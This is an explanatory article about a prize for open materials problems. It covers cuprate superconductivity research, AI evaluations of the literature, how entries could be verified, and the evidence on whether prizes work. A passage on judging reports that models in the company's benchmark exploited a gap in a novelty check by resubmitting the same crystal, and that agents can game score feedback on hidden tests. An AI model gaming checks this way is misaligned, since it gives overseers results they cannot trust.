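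*Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (Roth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started its networks from several plausible states and compared the final energies. At U = 8t and a doping of one eighth, the plain model had stripes eight sites apart, with one hole for each site along a stripe. Once t′ went below about −0.1t, stripes four sites apart, each with half as many holes, had lower energy and superconducted. In real cuprates of this type, t′ is usually between −0.1t and −0.4t.

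Other networks found only stripes. Rende, Viteritti and Georges (2026), in *Superconductivity in the t-t' Hubbard Model from Symmetry-Preserving Neural-Network Quantum States*, think these networks got stuck. The Hubbard model treats every site alike, but a network can settle on stripes in one position and fail to find anything better. They designed a network that has to treat every site alike. It can still represent stripes, but only as a pattern in how electrons are arranged relative to each other.

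Two runs of this network from different random starting points reached the same energy. Two runs without the restriction ended with different stripes and higher energies. On a 12-by-12 grid, the energy was −0.7443t per site, compared with −0.7414t for the network in *Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* (2025). With t = 0.4 eV, the difference is about a thousandth of an electronvolt per site, so these calculations must be extremely accurate.

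| Study | t′/t | U/t | Doping | Superconductivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 0 | 8 | 1/8 | None found |
| Roth and colleagues | 0 | 4 | 1/6 | Yes, without stripes |
| Roth and colleagues | −0.3 | 8 | 1/8 | Yes, with stripes |
| Rende and colleagues | −0.2 | 8 | 1/8 | Yes, pairing strength 0.022 ± 0.001 |

The value of 0.022 agrees with Xu's estimate, although the two teams used different methods and grid shapes. This agreement is strong evidence that the model superconducts at these settings. It is less clear whether the stripes would survive on an infinite grid. A better network could also find a non-superconducting state with lower energy.

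### Four explanations for the pairing

A simulation can show that the electrons pair without showing why. The four main explanations overlap, and more than one may be partly right.

**Spin fluctuations** are the explanation with the most support. A hole in an antiferromagnet breaks the magnetic links to its four neighbours. Two holes far apart break eight links, but two side by side break only seven, which saves energy. Doping destroys the regular magnetic pattern, but short-lived patches of it remain and can still pull holes together.

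This explanation also accounts for the d-wave shape. In BCS theory, the strength of pairing Δ at each electron momentum **k** satisfies

Δ(**k**) = −Σ V(**k**, **k**′) Δ(**k**′) / 2E(**k**′)

Here V is the interaction and E is the energy needed to create an excitation. For an attraction, V is negative and Δ can have the same sign everywhere. For a repulsion, V is positive, so Δ must change sign between the momenta that V links most strongly. Antiferromagnetic fluctuations mainly link momenta that differ by (π, π), measured with the distance between copper atoms as 1. The simplest solution is

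Δ(**k**) = ½ Δ₀ (cos kₓ − cos k_y)

This is −Δ₀ at (π, 0) and +Δ₀ at (0, π). Several theorists predicted this shape before experiments confirmed it.

In 2022 Séamus Davis and colleagues tested the link with magnetism more directly in a bismuth cuprate. The distance between each copper atom and the oxygen above it varies slightly across the crystal, which changes the energy an electron needs to move from oxygen to copper. Where that energy was lower, which should make J larger, they found more electron pairs. The effect was about as large as theorists had predicted for pairing through J.

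The main difficulty is that the same electrons produce the spin fluctuations and pair through them. In an ordinary metal, phonons are much slower than electrons, so theorists can safely ignore many corrections. They can't safely do this with spin fluctuations, so a calculation can leave out something important.

In Philip Anderson's 1987 proposal of **resonating valence bonds**, the electrons in the insulator are already paired as singlets that constantly change partners. The pairs can't carry current because every site is occupied, but once doping makes room, they can move and the material superconducts. This explains why such good superconductors come from an insulator, and the pseudogap could be a state in which the pairs exist but don't yet move coherently.

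The energies make the idea plausible. Fixed singlets have an energy of −0.375J per site, higher than the −0.5J of a simple up–down pattern. Singlets that change partners can get close to −0.67J, the lowest possible value. But the lowest-energy state is still an antiferromagnet, as is real lanthanum copper oxide. Nobody has clearly observed the separate carriers of spin and charge that many versions of the theory predict, either.

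**Phonons** may help even if they are not the main cause. In 2001, photoemission experiments showed that the speed of electrons in several cuprates changes abruptly at an energy of about 0.07 eV, close to the energy of some oxygen vibrations. The isotope effect also becomes much larger at low doping. In 2021, a Stanford-led group studied a cuprate made of chains instead of layers and found an attraction between neighbouring electrons that is not in the plain Hubbard model. Phonons are a likely source of this attraction. But a theory based on phonons alone would have to explain the d-wave shape and the very small isotope effect where Tc is highest.

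**Competing or intertwined orders** may limit Tc. Experimenters have known since the mid-1990s that the charge in some cuprates forms regular waves, and have since found such waves in most of the main families. *Disorder raises the critical temperature of a cuprate superconductor* (2019) reports that irradiating a cuprate weakened these waves and raised Tc by 50%. Disorder normally weakens superconductivity, so the increase is good evidence that the waves were suppressing it.

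Stanford University's *Superconductivity and charge density waves caught intertwining at the nanoscale* describes the reverse test, in which physicists switched off superconductivity in YBCO with a laser pulse and used X-rays to watch the charge waves become more orderly. But the two can also coexist. The US Department of Energy's *What Makes High Temperature Superconductivity Possible?* reports that short-range superconductivity strengthened the waves in another cuprate, which supports the idea that both come from the same repulsion. Competition between the two can explain why Tc isn't higher, but not what pairs the electrons.

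### New experiments on the pseudogap and the crystal

Older measurements gave some support to the idea that electrons pair before they superconduct. In one bismuth cuprate, an electrical signal usually associated with superconductivity persists up to about 50 K, well above Tc. But McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reports experimental evidence that the pseudogap competes with superconductivity and may not help create it. If so, theories that treat the pseudogap mainly as an early stage of pairing are harder to defend. The result doesn't settle whether spin fluctuations or phonons pair the electrons, since either could do so while another order competes with superconductivity.

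University of Warwick chemists found a different complication in October 2026 by using X-rays to map the inside of a crystal from the lanthanum copper oxide family in three dimensions. The crystal should have had the same structure throughout, but it was a patchwork of two slightly different structures. The boundaries between them were about 150 nanometres wide, hundreds of times wider than expected (SciTechDaily, *40 Years of Superconductor Science Just Got Turned Upside Down*, 2026).

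Electron pairs in a cuprate are only a few nanometres across, so a boundary this wide could have its own Tc. An experiment that averages over the whole crystal may then measure a mixture of several materials. The headline is too strong, because the map shows where the atoms are, not what pairs the electrons. But some of the features theorists have been trying to explain may come from the patchwork rather than from a uniform cuprate.

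### Language models and the cuprate literature

Thousands of papers report experiments on cuprates, and many seem to contradict each other. A language model that could sort through them would be useful even if it could not produce a theory.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues tested six AI systems on cuprate superconductivity. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, and the team collected 1,726 experimental papers. Four systems answered from their training and web searches, while two used the collected papers. The specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

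The systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer. Google's NotebookLM, which used the collected papers, gave the most balanced and best-supported answers overall. But the systems often missed evidence when it was worded differently from the question. For example, the specialists listed ten kinds of evidence for a quantum critical point, and even the best answers included only a few. Some relevant papers in the collection did not contain that term.

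The systems also cited early claims about pairing in some cuprates without mentioning that later experiments had overturned them. None could properly interpret a graph, a serious weakness in a field where much of the evidence is in graphs. All six systems date from late 2024, though, so the grades are a poor guide to current models.

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to measure opinion instead. It covered the most cited tenth of papers on superconductivity from each year since 1950, about 18,000 in all. The model scored each paper's support for nine possible mechanisms from 0 to 5, and 5,446 papers supported at least one. Antiferromagnetic fluctuations, phonons and strong repulsion between electrons were the most commonly supported. These papers cover all superconductors, so many of those supporting phonons are about ordinary metals.

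Cheng and colleagues found no consensus on how high-temperature superconductors work. Support for resonating valence bonds and related ideas has faded in recent decades. For cuprates, charge waves gained support when the team gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques. Part of that gain may come from the weighting, which gives a technique introduced in 2006 only 37% of the weight of one introduced in 2026. The team also acknowledges that popularity isn't evidence that a mechanism is correct.

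So far, the neural-network wavefunctions have contributed more to the physics than the language models have. Physicists chose the model, the settings and the symmetry, and the networks did a calculation that would otherwise have been infeasible.

### Three things a theory could mean

**Solving the Hubbard model** is the most clearly defined task. Rende and colleagues have largely settled whether the model superconducts at absolute zero for one doping, one repulsion and one value of t′. A full solution would cover the whole phase diagram. In 2024 Fedor Šimkovic and colleagues found a pseudogap in the plain model that seemed to turn into the striped state as the temperature approached zero. The strange metal and the transition temperature are harder because they require accurate calculations at many temperatures.

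**The model may not describe real cuprates**, because it leaves out the oxygen atoms, where most of the holes sit. Qin and colleagues say that theorists may need to include the oxygen explicitly, and that even small changes in the hopping terms can change the lowest-energy state. For example, reducing t from 0.4 to 0.32 eV would bring the magnetic coupling J down to the measured 0.13 eV, but it would also raise U/t from 8 to 10, where the balance between stripes and superconductivity may be different. A convincing theory would have to match the magnetism, the stripes and the superconductivity of one material with a single set of values.

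**Predicting transition temperatures** would be the most useful result for anyone looking for new superconductors. Strontium-doped lanthanum copper oxide and the simplest mercury cuprate both have single copper-oxide layers separated by other atoms, yet the first superconducts up to about 38 K and the second up to about 94 K. Calculations in 2001 showed that cuprates with stronger diagonal hopping tend to have higher transition temperatures, which may partly explain the difference. But nobody can yet calculate both temperatures from their atoms' positions.

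## How could anyone tell that an entry is right?

Judges can test an entry by comparing its predictions with measurements or calculations that the entrant has never seen. A good test would catch most wrong answers, but it could not certify a right one the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. The public rules set no standard of proof, so the company and its advisers would have to agree on the tests before serious entries arrive.

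### What a proof checker does

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

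Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, believed the proof before he understood it. He writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did so because Lean had certified it and specialists had read and understood it. An earlier attempted proof, which he blogged about in 2019, had turned out to be wrong.

A checker can also handle proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Later in November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. Mathematicians still have to check that the theorem stated in the code is the one they meant, but the statement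 is far shorter than the proof.

### Why a material has no certificate

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but a theory of a material also needs assumptions that are true of the material. Lean could in principle confirm that the Hubbard model superconducts, but only experiments can confirm that the electrons in a cuprate behave like those in the model. An experiment can mislead if the sample is impure or the signal has another cause.

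Both happened with LK-99, a lead phosphate containing copper. On 22 July 2023 a group in Seoul reported that it superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Its resistance dropped sharply near 104°C, and a piece partly floated above a magnet. About ten days later, a DFT calculation by Sinéad Griffin at Berkeley found energy bands of a kind common in high-temperature superconductors, which many people took as support for the claim.

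Other laboratories soon found ordinary explanations. The recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose resistance drops at about 104°C because its crystal structure changes. Researchers at Peking University found that their samples half-floated because they had a weak form of the magnetism found in iron. A Max Planck group in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators. By 16 August, 25 days after the first claim, *Nature* had reported that LK-99 was not a superconductor. A committee of Korean specialists reached the same conclusion in December.

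The check was quick because the ingredients are common and any laboratory with a furnace could try the recipe. Light-driven K₃C₆₀ needs rare lasers, and physicists have argued about it for 11 years. A theory of the cuprates would be even harder to check, because it would not give other laboratories a sample to make and measure.

### Three kinds of scientific problem

The University of Michigan's computational science institute, MICDE, is compiling a public list of open problems that AI might solve without new experiments. OpenAI and two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne, are helping. MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* divides scientific problems into three "regimes":

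- **Regime A, pure reasoning.** The existing data and theory already contain the answer, but nobody has put them together in the right way.
- **Regime B, computing.** Scientists have a model they trust, and the difficulty is searching through an enormous number of possibilities with it.
- **Regime C, measurement.** The existing data fit more than one answer, or the models aren't trustworthy enough, so someone has to do new experiments.

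The Atlas accepts only the first two. Each entry must state a question, the form an answer should take and a way to verify it. Anyone who solves a problem must submit their code, data and a write-up so that an independent group can reproduce the result.

In August 2026, MICDE's *The Atlas* listed only four problems, all in theoretical physics and close to pure mathematics. One was whether certain numbers that describe the shapes used in string theory have an upper limit. The materials category was still empty, perhaps because it is harder to specify how to verify an answer there.

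The table is an independent attempt to classify the five prize problems, which MICDE has not done. It splits two of the problems because their parts differ.

| Problem | Regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DFT for molecules and simple solids | B | Accurate reference values exist, so a computer can score each new functional |
| DFT for strongly correlated materials | C, for now | No calculation is accurate enough to serve as a reference, so judges need measurements |
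| Silicon–oxide interface | B | Quantum mechanics gives the forces between atoms, but simulations are too small and too short |
| Heat flow through grains | C | Estimates of the resistance of diamond's grain boundaries differ by a factor of ten |
| Effects of light | C | The optical data on K₃C₆₀ fit both a metal and a superconductor |
| Cuprates: solving the Hubbard model | B | The equation is known exactly, and the difficulty is solving it |
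| Cuprates: explaining the pairing | A or C | Thousands of published experiments may contain the answer, or may be too inconsistent to give it |

The silicon interface is the least certain of the B problems, because small errors in DFT energies cause large errors in the predicted number of defects. The two problems wholly in regime C would probably not qualify for the Atlas. An AI agent could suggest a theory for either, but someone with a laboratory would have to do the experiments, and the public rules don't mention who would pay for them.

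### A test for each problem

For each of the five problems, the judges should publish the pass mark in advance and keep the answers secret. Entrants would submit a finished method or a dated set of predictions, which they could not change afterwards.

**Density functional theory.** Judges could commission 200 new reference values. Some would be molecular energies from accurate wavefunction methods. The rest would be lattice sizes and band gaps measured on solids outside the usual databases, including magnetic oxides. They would run each functional themselves. A winner would have to beat the best existing functional of similar speed in every group, because a good average can hide a serious failure on one kind of material.

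A functional could pass this test with the wrong electron density, since an error in the density can cancel an error in the energy formula. In 2017 Michael Medvedev and colleagues tested 128 functionals on atoms and ions. Many developed since the early 2000s gave less accurate densities than older ones, even though the energies from functionals had been getting more accurate. Judges could catch density errors by scoring the density too.

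**The silicon interface.** A laboratory could grow oxides under three unusual sets of conditions, for which no published counts exist, and measure the density of dangling bonds in each. Suppose a prediction passes if it is within a factor of two of all three results. An entrant who knew only that each density lies between 0.01 and 1 per square nanometre could still get lucky:

1. On a logarithmic scale, the passing range covers log 4 / log 100, or 30%, of the possible values.
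2. The chance of guessing all three is 0.30³, or about 2.7%, if the guesses are independent.
3. With 100 such entries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

Judges could guard against this by testing every winner again on new samples. They could also require the whole photoemission spectrum, which is much harder to guess than a single number.

**Heat flow through grains.** Entrants could receive microscope maps of unpublished films and predict how well each film conducts heat vertically and sideways. Two laboratories should measure every film first, because published values for similar diamond films differ by a factor of about four.

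The films need a wide range of grain sizes. Suppose a model overestimates the conductivity of a perfect diamond crystal by a factor of two. With a boundary resistance of 10⁻⁹ square metre kelvins per watt, the simple formula would give a prediction only about 2% too high for 100-nanometre grains but 71% too high for 10-micrometre grains, so a test on fine-grained films alone would miss the error. At least one film should also be made of a material that the entrant has never used to fit the model.

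**Effects of light.** Judges could choose ten combinations of material and laser pulse that nobody has tried. For each, entrants would predict whether a new state appears, how long it lasts and how strongly it pushes out a magnetic field. If nothing happens in eight of the ten, an entrant who always predicts "no effect" will be right 80% of the time, so most of the marks should go to the cases where something happens.

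A wrong theory could still do well if it shares its main prediction with the right one. For example, several theories of K₃C₆₀ predict a strong response at a particular frequency. The most useful cases are therefore those where the theories disagree.

**Cuprate superconductivity.** For the Hubbard model, an entrant could submit a wavefunction, and anyone with enough computing power could recalculate its energy. This would partly verify the entry, because a lower energy than the previous record is a real improvement. But a wavefunction can come very close to the lowest possible energy and still have the wrong kind of order, such as stripes where there should be none.

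To test a theory of real cuprates, judges could ask entrants to predict how squeezing a crystal along one axis changes its transition temperature, magnetism and stripes, using the same parameter values for all three. The measurements should come after the prediction, because even a wrong theory could match known data if it has enough adjustable parameters.

A test based only on transition temperatures could reject a correct theory. In 1957 BCS theory could not predict a metal's transition temperature from its atoms, but it convinced physicists partly by explaining two results that seemed to conflict. Just below the transition temperature, atomic nuclei exchange energy with the electrons faster than above it, while the metal absorbs less sound. If the electrons were simply no longer taking part, both effects should have weakened. Physicists might confirm a theory of the cuprates in a similar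 way, through a measurement that the judges had not thought of. The rules could allow entrants to propose their own test if the judges agree to it before anyone does the experiment.

For entries that rely on computing, a second group could also rebuild the method from its written description. If that group got different predictions, the original probably depended on a bug or on undisclosed adjustments. Matching predictions would be weaker evidence, because both groups could be making the same wrong assumption.

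### Too many entries and too few judges

Anyone with access to a good language model can produce a long, technical and plausible theory in a day. Mathematicians can let a computer reject failed proofs. MICDE cites a project that attempted 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If a similar project produced 353 theories of the cuprates, specialists would have to find the mistakes in almost all of them. At two days per theory, that would take one person more than three years.

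Quick reviews are unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, gave a set of papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A prize jury could use the numerical tests to screen entries and read only those that pass.

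The people best qualified to judge a cuprate theory have usually spent years developing or defending one. A physicist who favours spin fluctuations may be too hard on a theory based on phonons, or too easy on one that resembles their own. Before reading any entries, judges who favour rival theories could agree on a measurement for which those theories predict different results. It would then be harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result.

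Models can also tune their answers to a test. In the company's benchmark, some found a gap in the novelty check and submitted the same crystal many times. Even a secret test leaks information if the judges report a score after each attempt, because an agent can keep whichever changes raise the score. Judges could prevent most of this by reporting only pass or fail, limiting each entrant to one attempt a year and replacing the test regularly. They would also need to check identities to stop one person from entering under several names.

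### Is AI much worse at work that is hard to check?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check the result of a verifiable task. An open-ended task also requires the model to judge which approach is worth trying and when the answer is good enough.

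One likely cause is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well in mathematics and programming, where scoring is automatic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in those two fields. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

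Kapoor and Narayanan also worked with Kirgis and colleagues on the most direct test. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

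This is useful evidence from a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were low enough that this probably didn't change the verdict. Other tests had similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its own benchmark, Discovered Materials found a similar gap between proposing materials and writing recipes for them.

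The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good reason to doubt that the gap will last. A computer could check the finished proof, but to find it the system had to do much more than raise a score. It had to choose among many possible approaches and combine ideas from several areas of mathematics. Specialists who read the proof told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". If training on checkable problems can teach a model to choose a promising direction in mathematics, some of that skill may carry over to physics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, so newer models may do better than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested.

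This reply is most convincing for DFT and the Hubbard model, where an agent can calculate an error or energy and learn from it within minutes or hours. It is weaker for heat flow, light and the cause of pairing in the cuprates, where an agent may have to wait months for a laboratory to test one idea, and a negative result may only mean that the sample was bad.

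## Do prizes like this produce solutions?

Prizes can attract many people to a problem, and one careful historical study suggests that they also lead to extra inventions. Those inventions were farm machines, which judges could test in a field. There is much less evidence that cash prizes help people explain phenomena such as superconductivity.

### Who pays for failure

Unlike a grant, a prize pays only for a result, so the entrants bear the cost and the risk. The sponsor also doesn't have to guess which researcher or method will succeed.

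The prize is cheap for Discovered Materials unless the problems are easier than they look. The company would pay $1 million if all five were solved, about 11% of the $9 million it raised in August. If each problem has a 5% chance of being solved, the expected cost is 5 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $50,000. A $1 million grant would pay for roughly ten years of work by one junior researcher, and the company would lose the money if the work failed.

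If the five chances are independent, there is a 77% chance that the company pays nothing. The chances may not be independent, because one much better AI model could solve several problems at once. That wouldn't change the expected cost of $50,000, but it would make a large payout more likely, so the company can't safely set aside only that amount.

For an entrant who cares only about the money, the work is worth doing if it costs less than $200,000 times the chance of winning. The table uses rough costs for different kinds of work. The AI agent's cost is the model budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their research agents.

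| Work | Rough cost | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One six-day run of an AI agent | $3,000 | 1.5% |
| One theorist for a year | $100,000 | 50% |
| Growing 200 test films at $500 each | $100,000 | 50% |
| Building a laboratory with ultrafast lasers | $1 million or more | Impossible |

The prize therefore mainly suits people who can attempt a problem cheaply, or whose salaries and equipment someone else already pays for. A $200,000 award would not justify building a laser laboratory, but a university group that has studied cuprates for years could enter at little extra cost.

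The economist Brian Wright compared prizes, patents and research contracts in 1983. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, summarises his model in a review of the evidence. In the model, prizes and patents work better than contracts when nobody knows how much the research will cost. Prizes work better than patents when the sponsor knows what a solution is worth. Ideally, the prize equals that value. The main drawback of a prize is that rival teams may duplicate each other's work and keep useful findings secret.

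A theory of the cuprates fits part of this model well, because the cost of developing it is very uncertain and its author could not patent it. But the theory would probably be worth far more than $200,000 to society, so the prize is much smaller than the model recommends.

### A century of farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the Society made 1,986 awards. It usually announced the prizes a year before each show, so the researchers could check whether a prize for harvesting machines, for example, led to more entries and patents for them.

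The Society might have offered prizes in areas where inventors were already making progress. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated the prizes between three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. The results from those years are the most useful, because progress in ploughs, for example, is unlikely to have sped up every third year without the prizes.

During those years, a gold medal was associated with 144% more entries and 12 to 16% more patents. Doubling the prize money was associated with about 12% more entries, but less than 1% more patents. The prize money was only about a third of the price of one winning machine. Inventors seem to have valued the award mostly as advertising.

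The study also found little sign that inventors had switched from one kind of machine to another, so the prizes probably produced some extra invention. But some of the extra patents may have come from inventors who wanted legal protection before showing their machines in public, and over the whole century the prizes had no clear effect on patents. The Society also offered only 16 gold medals in the years studied, and their effect on entries became small and uncertain in one analysis that accounted for prize money.

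Good tests made the awards credible. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into bundles. After a field trial, the judges decided none of the machines worked well enough and withheld the medal. A year later they awarded it to an improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

The trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, roughly ten times the prize money the Society offered at an average show. Discovered Materials may face a similar imbalance, since new measurements to judge the entries could easily cost more than the expected payout of $50,000.

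The Royal Society of Arts, another British society, had much less success with its prizes. *Prestige and Profit*, Khan's study of the society between 1750 and 1850, found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually skipped the prizes and took out patents. The society eventually called its efforts "futile" and blamed its own hostility to patents. The Agricultural Society let inventors enter patented machines, which may partly explain why its prizes did better. *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes* (Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, 2017) also concludes from a mathematical model that cash and patent rights work best together.

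### A modern X Prize

The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) used it to compare the theory of prizes with practice. They interviewed teams and organisers, attended the main events and surveyed the entrants.

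The contest drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). Together the teams spent far more than the prize money, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. Many told the researchers that they wanted publicity, new customers or fun, and that winning was not an important motive. Similarly, in the earlier Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, 26 teams spent more than $100 million in pursuit of $10 million.

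After the car prize had begun, its organisers had to split the contest into two divisions and add two races. Murray thinks such changes are almost inevitable, but says organisers must be fair to the teams already competing. In 2010 three teams shared the full $10 million. None of their cars went into mass production, so meeting the technical target was not enough to create a successful product. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the cars the teams would have built without the prize.

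That weakness is common. Even Challenge Works, which has a commercial interest in prizes, acknowledges that there is little robust evidence of their effects and that much of the literature relies on historical cases.

In an experiment by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons, described in NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition*, a single large prize led to more novel projects than several smaller prizes with the same total value. One $200,000 award per problem may therefore encourage bolder ideas. But a team with half a solution gets nothing and has little reason to share it.

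Discovered Materials has met some of the conditions that helped earlier prizes. Nobody knows the best route to a solution, people outside the field can apparently enter, and the announcement attracted attention. But the company has not published a clear test or said who will own the results. Its approval also matters less to a physicist than a gold medal did to a plough maker, because anyone who explained the cuprates would probably become famous without the company's help.

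The silicon interface and heat flow problems are most like the farm machines, because judges can compare a method's predictions with measurements. A prize is more likely to help with these problems than with the cuprates.

### Other prizes for open problems and AI

Mathematicians have offered money for unsolved problems for decades. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven in 2000 and set aside $7 million for their solutions. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, offered small sums for solutions. The website Conjectures.io, part of the cryptocurrency network Bittensor, now offers separate bounties on many of Erdős's problems, which it lists under *Open problems*.

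Two recent prizes were for AI systems. The ARC Prize uses visual puzzles that most people can solve but that are hard to prepare for by memorising examples. The Manchester Prize is a British government competition for useful applications of AI.

| Prize | Amount | Main rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay Millennium Prizes | $1 million for each of seven problems | A published solution that mathematicians still accept after two years | Grigori Perelman solved one and refused the money in 2010 |
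| Erdős's own prizes | From $25 to several thousand dollars | Harder problems earned more | He and his friends paid for many solutions |
| Conjectures.io | $6,720 on many problems | The proof checker Lean must accept a proof of the exact statement | At least five entries marked as solved |
| ARC Prize 2024 | $600,000 grand prize | Score 85% on hidden puzzles with limited computing, and publish the code | The best eligible entry scored 53.5% |
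| First Manchester Prize | £1 million | Judges chose the best of ten finalists | Polaron, a materials company, won in 2025 |

The Clay prize probably did not cause Perelman's proof, since he began the work in the 1990s, before the prize existed, and didn't want the money. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Scott Aaronson described it on his blog. The proof also covers the original Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, but the institute can't pay for it before late 2028 because of the two-year rule. A million dollars is also small for a leading AI company, which gains far more from the publicity.

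Smaller bounties could matter more to people who pay for their own computing. One project mentioned earlier spent a few hundred dollars on each of 353 Erdős problems and solved nine. At $300 per problem, each solution would have cost almost $12,000, more than a bounty of $6,720. The calculation will change as models improve. Entrants can also choose the easier problems, because Conjectures.io offers the same amount for many problems of very different difficulty. One of them is a famous question about evenly spaced numbers for which Erdős offered $5,000.

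The Manchester Prize reduced entrants' risk by giving each of its ten finalists £100,000 before choosing a winner. Polaron won with AI that links images of a material's internal structure to its performance, which is close to what Discovered Materials wants for its problems on grains and heat. Polaron's win shows that a prize can reward useful progress in this area without requiring a complete solution.

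The ARC Prize shows that a contest's official entries can leave out important AI results. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a hidden set of puzzles similar to the prize's, above the prize threshold. It could not win because it used far more computing than the rules allowed and OpenAI had not published it. An AI company could likewise solve one of the materials problems and never enter, especially if it had to reveal how its model worked.

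### Are open problems a good test of AI?

Ordinary benchmarks become less reliable as their questions and answers spread across the internet and developers train new models on them, because a high score may then partly reflect memory. Unsolved problems avoid this because they have no known answers to memorise. Their solutions are also useful in themselves, whereas a perfect exam score is useful only as evidence about the model.

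A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found them in existing papers that the mathematician who maintained the list didn't know about. The search was helpful, but it produced no new mathematics. Judges of a cuprate theory would need to check whether it had already been published, since physicists have written thousands of papers on the subject.

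A test with five pass-or-fail questions also gives very little information while every score is zero. Treat the five problems as independent and equally hard:

- A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem would fail all five 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59.
- A model with a 45% chance would still fail all five about one time in 20, because 0.55⁵ is 0.05.

AI could therefore improve a lot before anyone won. A first success would be much more informative, but the company could use that problem as a test only once, because later models could learn the published solution.

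Partial scores would help because they could show improvement years before a complete solution. Judges could record the error of each new density functional, or the number of missing bonds that a simulation predicts at a silicon interface. Schock reports that Sridhar wants to judge progress from the entries, which could work if the company scores them all the same way. Explanations of the cuprates are harder to score, because a theory can be more detailed than its predecessor without being any closer to correct.

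The sponsor also benefits from publicity even if nobody wins. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, accused the main AI companies of using mathematics "to attract investment". Although its five problems are important, Discovered Materials is open to a milder version of this criticism, because it received international press coverage for a prize it may never have to pay.

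### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for using unsolved problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

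The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that a solution is only a proxy for understanding. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, describes this objection in detail. In the past, a mathematician usually needed a new idea to solve a famous problem. Others then discussed the idea, simplified it and eventually taught it to students. If AI companies race to produce as many answers as possible, they may get the answers without the ideas. The medallists also complain that companies have rushed out announcements without properly crediting earlier work, and worry that students will lose the problems on which they learn to do research.

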